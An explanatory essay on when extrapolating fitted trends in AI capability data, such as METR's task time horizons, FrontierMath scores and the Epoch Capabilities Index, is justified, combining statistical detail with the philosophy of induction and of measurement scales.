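# When Fitted Trends in AI Compute and Benchmark Data Justify Extrapolation

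## What a forecast from a fitted trend claims

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to measurements of some quantity and extends it to dates or values that nobody has yet observed. Moore's Law began this way. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw the density of components on a chip double roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same with the computation used to train models, test scores, and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

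METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the best-known of these forecasts in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, most of them in software. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the results and extended it. If the trend holds, AI models will become able to do tasks that take a person more than a month (167 working hours) sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. The researchers called this a naive extrapolation, and in their abstract they made it conditional on the results carrying over to real software work.

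This forecast predicts a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, or another stated rate. METR estimates it from models' success on tasks that human professionals have also been timed on. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, so a horizon of 167 hours does not mean that a model works unattended for a month. At the 50% rate, the model also still fails half of the tasks of that length.

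METR plotted the time horizon against each model's release date. The result is an *ordered series*, meaning measured values placed along a second quantity so that their order carries information. The curve is

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date,

where α sets the height of the line and β its slope. The gap between an observed value and the line is a *residual*, and Kwa and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which picks the α and β that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. A curve whose parameters someone has chosen so as to come closest to the data is a *fitted trend*, and the *fit* is close when the residuals are small.

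The data run from 2019 to early 2025, with horizons ranging from well under a minute for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the set. The predicted month-long horizon, 167 hours, is about 170 times that maximum. It is also longer than any task in the collection, the longest of which took people around 30 hours. The forecast therefore goes beyond METR's observations in both date and performance, and METR's tasks at the time could not have measured a month-long horizon directly.

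### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it stands at h₀ × 2^(t/T). Take a model with a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of seven months:

| Months elapsed | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
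|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the horizon | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The middle row curves sharply upward on an ordinary axis. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, and the points fall on a straight line. Its slope is one doubling every seven months.

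Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years at that rate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, the trend would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2029. The published range is a little later, presumably because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the trend line. The six years of data covered roughly ten doublings, and the projection assumes the trend will continue for about seven more.

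On a logarithmic axis, overstating every horizon by the same factor delays the forecast by a fixed amount. If METR had overstated them all by a factor of ten, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years, so the researchers could say that week-long tasks would still be within reach inside a decade. They also trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all the models up or down together and leaves the slope much the same. An error in the slope does more damage because it compounds. Over three years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 35, and one of four months multiplies it by 512.

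### Inside the data and beyond them

*Interpolation* is prediction inside the range of the observed data, and *extrapolation* is prediction outside it. Estimating the time horizon of an untested model from mid-2024 is interpolation, because METR has measured models released before and after it, and those measurements limit how wrong the estimate can be. A forecast for 2029 is extrapolation, because all the measured models were released earlier. Two curves that nearly coincide within the data can diverge soon after the last point, and the forecaster cannot use the data to choose between them.

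Kwa and colleagues also checked their trend by extrapolating it backwards. Their early work covered only models from 2023 onward and gave a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars. They then wrote 66 tasks of less than a minute each, short enough to measure what GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could do. The trend fitted to the later models had a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 for the whole period, and agreed well with the older models when extended back to 2019. Agreement outside the fitted range is stronger evidence for a trend than a close fit within it. But this check rests on three old models, and the researchers fitted the trend after those models had been released.

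Trends also differ in what is on the horizontal axis. METR's chart uses dates, which stand in for everything that has changed over time, including spending, hardware and training methods. A forecaster who extends such a trend assumes that these changes together will keep improving models at the same rate.

Other trends are fitted against *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links a model's average prediction error on text, or another measure, to compute, model size or data. It can give a value for a model of a certain size, but not the date when someone will build one. A forecast against compute makes one of its drivers explicit, but to get a date, the forecaster has to add a separate forecast of compute, and that second trend has to hold too. If a formula put some capability at 100 times today's compute,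 the wait would be about 23 months if compute doubled every 3.4 months, and 40 months if it doubled every six.

### The series that forecasters use

Training compute is the simplest of these series because it measures an input and requires no judgement about what a model can do. Amodei and Hernandez (2018), cited by Kwa and colleagues, found that the compute used in AI training doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Their estimate covers only those years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts compute trends among the inputs with real predictive signal because they follow from the economics of hardware.

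Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks, measure results instead. A single benchmark rarely supports a long trend, because models soon approach its maximum score and researchers move on to a harder one whose scores are not comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of model capability and benchmark difficulty. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and continually updated version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which gives each model a single score. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, the leader in late 2025, scored 2.65, and the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. The method does not use release dates to score models, so it does not build in the steady rise. According to Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are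 Wrong*, METR estimated that an internal version of such an index at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

Ho and colleagues also extended their trend line. Three more years at the same pace gave a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. They used the correlation between their scores and METR's results to convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called this forecast naive as well, and noted that it does not account for what drives the trend.

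Time horizons are now much longer than the 59 minutes of March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes both the original series and a current one, for which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the chart that Naam reproduces shows Claude Mythos Preview, another model from early 2026, at 4 hours.

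METR's newest results, from tests of public models, appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes an updated chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

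### What a close fit leaves open

All of these forecasts start from a curve that lies near its data. What, beyond the close fit, entitles anyone to the predicted value?

A close fit is easy to get from only a few data points. Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from other scores and measured their success with R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for (1 is a perfect fit). Their combined scale reached 0.85. A single mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and the researchers warned that very high correlations come easily with so few points.

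The forecast also depends on the period chosen for the fit. When Kwa and colleagues used only the models of 2024, the doubling time fell from 212 days to 104. The same 7.4 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then end in the spring of 2027 instead of the middle of 2029. Least squares can't determine which years belong in the fit. Choosing them requires some reason to think that the conditions of 2024, or those of the whole six years, will last.

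### Who relies on these forecasts, and who rejects them

Many people act as if the question has a good answer. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading or accelerating, and that OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their scores on it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes scenarios of very rapid AI progress, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

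In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, perhaps less than a year away. He drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which he summarised as finding a roughly twofold speedup. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

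Sarma and colleagues recommend a more cautious use of forecasts, in which governments treat them as scenarios to prepare for and decide in advance which observations should change a plan. One such observation would be AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. They urge caution because the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes, and so no good way to tell how reliable its methods are.

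Some critics object to the measurements behind the trend line. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but argues that the whole exercise rests on a flawed premise, that human working time measures difficulty. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no information about AI replacing workers because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of human testers is small and biased. If either is right, even a perfectly steady trend would measure the wrong thing. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defends the measurement but objects to how readers interpreted it. It argues that the study provides little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, and that the evidence it does provide counts against the most aggressive forecasts.

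Naam disputes the predicted values themselves. He compares them with records of how AI agents perform inside the companies that build them. He estimates that agents complete real research tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after his own adjustment to the OpenAI figure. Estimates converted from the ECI to METR's scale are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively, and he says the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report growth, with estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam therefore disputes the slope of the trend, and the assumption that a line fitted to tasks a computer can score also describes the work of a research laboratory.

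## A list of instances and an ordered series of measurements

The simplest inference from past cases to a new one is *enumerative induction*, which goes from "all observed cases were so" to "the next case, or every case, will be so". For example, every piece of bread that someone has eaten so far was nourishing, so the next piece will be too. People reason this way about AI when they argue that the next model will fail some test because no model has ever passed it. Extrapolating a fitted trend rests on different premises, even though it can look like the same argument with more numbers, and it can lead to the opposite prediction from the same data.

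Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the inference from a list as one premise and a conclusion. With the unstated premise written out, it runs:

1. All observed instances of A were B.
2. The next instance of A is a case like the observed ones.
3. So the next instance of A will be B.

The inference from a series runs:

1. At positions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ (dates, say, or amounts of compute) a quantity had the values y₁, y₂, …, yₙ.
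2. These values lie close to a curve f, with residuals of typical size r.
3. At a new position x, the curve f still describes how y depends on x, and the errors are no larger than before.
4. So at x, the value of y will lie near f(x), give or take a few times r.

Either conclusion could be false even if every observation was accurate. Someone reasoning from a list treats the new case as interchangeable with the old ones, while someone reasoning from a series expects it to differ from them by an amount that depends on its position in the series.

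### Exchangeability and the rule of succession

The precise version of "interchangeable" is *exchangeability*, the assumption that shuffling the order of the observations would make no difference to what they support. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. As Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, defines it, a sequence of n trials is exchangeable if

P(X₁ = e₁, …, Xₙ = eₙ) = P(X₁ = e_π(1), …, Xₙ = e_π(n))

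for every string of results e₁, …, eₙ and every reordering π. In words, two strings with the same number of successes are equally probable, wherever in the string the successes fall. This is a weaker condition than independence. Flips of a bent coin are exchangeable for someone who does not know the bias, yet each flip tells that person something about the next.

The best-known formula for reasoning from a list is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. Laplace supposed that every trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

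∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals taken from 0 to 1. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the proportion of successes. Only the two counts matter. Zabell works out the probability of success, failure, success, success by applying the rule at each step: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. If the failure comes last instead, the factors are 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which also make 1/20.

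Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics have ridiculed the figure, but they usually leave out his next sentence, in which he wrote that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who knows what governs the days and seasons. The rule is for someone who knows only the count. Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in England, called the rule's probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise.

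The exact value also depends on Laplace's starting assumption about p. The logician W. E. Johnson, who introduced exchangeability in 1924, later derived a more general formula. For two outcomes it is (s + k)/(n + 2k), where k can be any positive number and Laplace's rule is the case k = 1. Some starting assumptions prevent learning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who considers every possible sequence of black and white among 101 ravens equally likely. After seeing 100 black ravens, this person still thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. That assumption is also exchangeable, so exchangeability alone does not make past cases a guide to new ones.

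Generalising to every case is harder than predicting the next one. If the first n cases were all B, Laplace's assumptions give a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 1) that all N cases in total will be B, and this shrinks towards zero as N grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys's objection that this low probability "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the general law some probability from the start, which the evidence can then raise.

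### One set of scores, read both ways

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how much the two arguments can differ. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives the next two records as 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 15 of 48 problems. By May 2026 the record was 48%.

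| | July 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score so far | 5% | 13% | 19% | 31% | 48% |

Suppose a forecaster in May 2026 has a list of 20 tested models, none of which has scored above half. The rule of succession gives the next model a chance of (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 1 in 22, of scoring above half. But the chance that the next 20 models all fail as well is 21/41, so the rule still gives a nearly even chance that at least one of them will succeed.

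Now take the scores in order. A least-squares line through the five records is

score = 2.6 + 4.5 × months since July 2025,

in percentage points, and no record lies more than about 3 points from it. Extended, the line crosses 50% in June 2026. The usual formula for the error of such a prediction, which assumes that the line continues and the scatter stays the same, makes the chance that the record exceeds half about two in three for June and about 98% for September. This is a forecast of the best score at each date, so it does not apply to a small, cheap model that someone happens to test next.

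Shuffling the scores removes the trend. Assigning the same five scores to the same dates in the order 19, 48, 5, 13, 31 reduces the slope to 0.3 points a month and increases one residual to 25 points. The list stays the same, with five scores and none above half. Fitting a trend therefore means giving up exchangeability, at least for the scores themselves. In this example, the direction of the trend is only weak evidence against exchangeability, because a running record can only go up. A fair test would include every tested model in order of release, even those that set no record.

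The outcome favoured the series, although the problem set changed along the way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the model of that name. The model soon solved the last remaining problem, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

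The line had predicted 65% for September, more than 30 points away from the actual score. But the line describes the old set, and the change of set may account for much of the gap. In the extreme case where 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for any of them, the highest possible score on that set would have been 58%. A score of 48% would then have meant solving 83% of the sound problems. The true effect was probably smaller, but the published scores do not show how much smaller.

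Some tests have only one round of results, so there is no rate of progress to extend. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. The rule of succession gives the next system a 1 in 7 chance of scoring above half, which is higher than the 1 in 22 for Tier 4 only because fewer systems have failed so far.

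### What the order adds

A series gives a direction and a rate, so a forecaster can use it to predict whether and when a value will be reached, even one that nobody has yet observed. None of the 20 models on the list scored above half, and the 1 in 22 chance comes entirely from Laplace's assumption that every value of p was initially equally likely. Each further failure lowers that chance. The prediction of 65% comes from the measurements and the premise that the line continues.

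The residuals also give the forecast an error size. Exchangeability returns at this point, because the forecaster writes each value as

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ

and treats the errors eᵢ as interchangeable. They may be large or small, but it should not matter which came early and which came late. Forecasters can check this. If the last several residuals all lie above the curve, the order of the errors does carry information, and the curve has probably missed something.

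A forecaster can't learn from any of this why the values rise or what might stop them. The Tier 4 line reaches 106% in June 2027, which is impossible, and the close fit up to May 2026 doesn't reveal the problem. The data alone also can't determine f, a difficulty that the philosopher Nelson Goodman developed into his "new riddle of induction".

### Hume's problem

What justifies either inference? In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no reasoning does. In Henderson's reconstruction, the inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes a Uniformity Principle, that the cases we have not seen resemble those we have. Hume allowed only two ways of arguing for such a principle:

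- A *demonstrative* argument establishes only what nobody can conceive to be false. But anyone can conceive that the course of nature changes, so no demonstrative argument will do.
- A *probable* argument draws on experience. But every argument from experience to the unobserved already relies on the principle, so this one would be circular.

Hume concluded that we expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, but he did not recommend giving it up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that the book in which he drew this conclusion also contains his rules for judging causes and effects, with little scepticism about using them.

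Hume's argument applies to a series as well as a list, with "the curve still holds at the new position" in place of the Uniformity Principle. We can suppose without contradiction that METR's time horizons will stop growing next month. The fact that people have extended the trend correctly before doesn't rule this out. Bertrand Russell addressed such appeals to past success in 1912, in the chapter *On Induction* (Standard Ebooks edition). He wrote that we have experience of "past futures", times that were once future, but not of "future futures", and the question is whether the two resemble each other. Kwa and colleagues' backward check gave them evidence about the years since 2019, but applying it to 2029 still requires the premise that Hume challenged.

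Hume's problem is therefore no reason to prefer either argument over the other. A critic who rejects METR's forecast merely because the future need not resemble the past must also give up the inference from "no model has done this" to "the next one won't". The disputes over AI forecasts are about which regularity to project.

### Russell's chicken

Russell's chapter also gives the standard example of induction failing. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Russell's moral is that the chicken needed a subtler idea of how far nature is uniform.

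As told, the chicken's story is a failure of enumerative induction. After 100 days on which the man fed it, the rule of succession gives a probability of 101/102 that he will feed it on day 101. A series of measurements would not have predicted the killing either. Suppose that someone weighs the chicken daily from day 20, when it weighs half a kilogram. It gains 25 grams a day, and no measurement is more than 20 grams off the trend line. This is an excellent series by the standards of AI forecasting, because it has 81 measurements by day 100 and the daily feed is a plausible cause of the growth. The trend predicts a weight of 2.525 kilograms on day 101, and the chicken may well weigh that in the morning, but the man kills it that afternoon.

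The forecast of the chicken's weight was right, but it could not predict the killing, which is not a value that a weight can take. The small residuals did not help either, because they measured the day-to-day scatter while the feeding went on. The chicken's growth even led to the killing, since the man was waiting for it to be heavy enough to eat. Benchmark series can end in a similar way. The Tier 4 scores stopped rising in September 2026 because the models had run out of problems.

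Some authors use the turkey story specifically as a warning about trends. Under the heading "Avoid Linear extrapolation", CAUSEweb, a website for statistics teachers, quotes a version by John Sener in which a turkey enjoys 1,000 days of "gradually improving circumstances" before Thanksgiving. But a turkey that ignored the improvement and only counted its good days would have been just as confident. Enumerative induction from a list of the farm's earlier birds, with the weight at which each one died, would have given a better prediction than an excellent trend for one bird. Some knowledge of why farmers feed birds would also have helped.

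### Whether a trend is only one instance

A sceptic can object that extrapolation is still enumerative induction, but over rates of change. The best Tier 4 score rose by 2.7, 6, 6 and 4.3 points a month between successive records. The forecaster concludes that the rate will again be between about 3 and 6 because it always has been. Exchangeability also returns, because shuffling the four stretches, each with its own gain and length, doesn't change the final score.

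Much of this objection is true, because every inductive argument treats something as constant, and extending a straight line treats its slope as constant. METR's forecast of a month-long time horizon extended about ten past doublings by seven more. If all ten had come on schedule and doublings were exchangeable, Laplace's assumptions would give a probability of 11/12 that the next one does too, but only 11/18, or 61%, that all seven do. This is only an illustration, because METR fitted a line to 13 models and did not observe ten separate doublings, but it shows how quickly confidence should fall as a forecast extends further, even for someone who accepts every premise.

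Still, a trend redescribed as a list of rates differs from the original list of models. The forecaster needs the order of the scores to calculate any rates, and must then decide which rate to treat as constant. Someone could list steady gains in points or steady doubling times, and the two lead to very different forecasts. The list of rates and the list of models also lead to different predictions about the next record on Tier 4, whatever the inference is called.

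A second version of the objection counts the whole trend as a single case. METR has observed only one history of AI progress, which seems far too little to generalise from. But the number of cases is a poor guide to the strength of an induction. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, observes that one instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalisation, while many instances sometimes give it only slender support, and that nothing in the form of the argument distinguishes the two. Elsewhere he argues that background facts about the subject make the difference. Hume similarly wrote that one careful experiment can be enough, because we also rely on the principle that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, which is supported by millions of other cases.

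Comparable support for a trend in AI would have to come from a record of how similar trends have turned out, or from knowledge of what drives the trend itself. That record is thin, as Sarma and colleagues complained.

The best reply to the sceptic is that a long series counts as more than one instance for some purposes but not for others. Each new measurement could have fallen far from the line. Fitting a line uses up two data points, so the five Tier 4 records provided three chances for the trend to fail, and METR's 13 models provided eleven. The trend held each time, which is evidence that it holds up against ordinary differences between models and developers. But all 13 models came out while spending on computation was growing quickly, so METR's data include no instance of what happens to the trend when that growth stops.

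## Whether the measured quantity means the same along the whole trend

Anyone who fits a line to a series of measurements assumes that one unit means the same at the bottom of the axis as at the top. Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which changed what a percentage point meant and caused part of the old line's error. The meaning of a unit can also drift in other measures without any visible change to the test.

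### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. We know from the places in a race that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the numbers are equal differences in the thing measured. Calendar years are an example, because 1990 to 2000 is as long as 2000 to 2010. But the year 2000 is not "twice" the year 1000, because the starting point is a convention. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too, as when we say that four hours is twice as long as two.

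The scales differ in how freely someone can relabel them without losing information. On a ratio scale, we can replace every value x by ax, with a positive, as when we turn hours into minutes. An interval scale also allows ax + b. An ordinal scale allows any function that keeps the order, which is enough to change the shape of a trend completely. Take five models, released a year apart, with scores of 1 to 5:

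| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Relabelled as 2^x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Relabelled as 60 − 60/x | 0 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 48 |

Scores rise steadily in the first row. In the second, the last gain is eight times the first, and in the third, the gains shrink from 30 points to 3. The models are in the same order in all three rows, so if the original scores were only ordinal, we couldn't tell whether progress was steady, accelerating or slowing.

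Charts of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and of AI time horizons may show much the same progress on different scales. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, which by that rule would mean 2.8 doublings of the time horizon a year, or a sevenfold increase. A reader who finds the straight ECI line reassuring and the steep horizon curve alarming may be reacting to the choice of axis.

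### Why capability scores lack a fixed unit

Arguably, no existing measure of AI capability has an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. A mathematics test score measures how often a model answers the test's questions correctly, and we use that rate as a sign of how good the model is at mathematics. If the score correlates even loosely with the rate, and the rate with ability, the model with the higher score is probably better at mathematics. Comparing the sizes of gains in ability would require both relations to be nearly exact. Nobody has shown that a rise from 20% to 30% reflects the same gain in mathematical ability as a rise from 80% to 90%.

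Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, such as chess players' Elo ratings, have a meaningful unit, the odds of winning. But those odds don't measure the margin of victory, so a model that beats its rival on 999 of 1,000 tests may do so by a tiny margin each time.

The ECI combines many benchmarks and takes its unit from an assumed curve. Its underlying formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

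with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50%, and each further unit of capability raises the score to 73%, 88% and 95%. Gains of 23, 15 and 7 points therefore count as equal because σ has that shape. Had the researchers used the cumulative normal curve, which often fits such data about as well, the third step would be only four fifths as large as the first.

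That discrepancy would not change the overall result. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the same basic curve shape for every benchmark. Benchmark designers also choose questions that distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. If newer benchmarks depart from the assumed shape, a one-unit gain on the index could come to represent a smaller or larger improvement over the years, even while the trend line stayed straight.

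A claim of acceleration depends on the measured quantity keeping the same meaning over time. METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 compares points gained per year before and after that date, so it assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement in both periods. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the speedup in well-defined tasks as 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

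Human working time seems to keep the same meaning along the whole trend, because an hour is a physical unit with a true zero. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this use of an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart. As Second Thoughts explains, it also let METR put tests of very different difficulty on one axis, from one-second software steps to research problems that take experts eight hours.

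The reply is right about the units on the axis, since an eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour one. Whether going from four to eight hours requires the same improvement in an AI system as going from four to eight minutes is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how METR determines task lengths.

### How METR turns successes into hours

The collection that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, each with instructions, a place to submit the solution and a program that scores it. Software engineers make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each AI system on each task several times and records whether each run succeeds, regardless of how long it takes.

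For each AI system separately, METR fits a logistic regression,

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α reflects the system's general ability and β is how much each doubling of task length hurts. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). METR reads off the 80% horizon from the same curve, at log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

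Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, makes a convenient example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

| Human time | 27 min | 1 h | 4 h 49 min | 8 h | 16 h |
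|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 71% | 50% | 43% | 33% |

The curve is very flat. On this estimate, Opus 4.5 failed more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but completed a third of tasks that take a person two working days.

The logistic form is a convenience, and a commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post, says that many other curves fit the successes about as well and still give exponential growth in the horizons. The curve's shape matters more away from the 50% mark. METR concedes in a note on the method's limits that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a different statistical model, states in its subtitle that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, but it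 accepts that METR's procedure gets the main story right.

The human timings contain errors too. METR ignores failed attempts, which it has found often fail for irrelevant reasons, but a person giving up after ten hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. The averages would have been about 25% higher if METR had used arithmetic rather than geometric means. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the dataset lists the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

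METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the timings gradually drifted by a factor of two across that range, the fitted doubling time would change by only about 8%. But Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timings by human testers. If the timings drifted by a factor of two between 2 and 16 hours, a range of only three doublings, a third of the measured progress there would be an error. The recent part of the trend is therefore much less secure than the trend since 2019.

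### Where equal ratios of time are unequal steps

METR's regression assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that can only rise, and estimated its shape from all the systems together. A second version also gave every task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

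The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

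Lee's article lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. On METR's axis, that is more than three doublings in 21 months. Most of that increase falls in the flat stretch, so on an axis of difficulty for AI, progress over those months would look slow and progress since then would look faster. A forecast made while models were crossing the flat stretch could overestimate later growth in the horizon, because a small gain in ability there can produce a large jump in the horizon.

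Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method does not assume the trend. Another reanalysis, posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, changed doubling times by less than 10% and individual horizons by up to a factor of 2.3. Both results fit METR's view that the slope is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

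### Which claims survive a bad scale

Claims about order stay true when a scale is replaced by another that keeps the same order. If GPT-5 outranks GPT-4 on one such scale, it outranks it on all of them. Claims about crossing a stated mark also stay true, because the mark is converted along with the scores. For example, "AI systems now complete half of METR's tasks that take people four hours" refers to certain tasks and a success rate, and doesn't depend on any theory of how ability grows.

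A doubling time is still correct if METR overstated every horizon by the same factor, but not if that factor grows with task length. If the correct horizon were the square root of the measured one, growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be 14 months rather than 7. An uneven error, such as a flat stretch in the middle of the axis, can also make steady growth look like acceleration, or the reverse.

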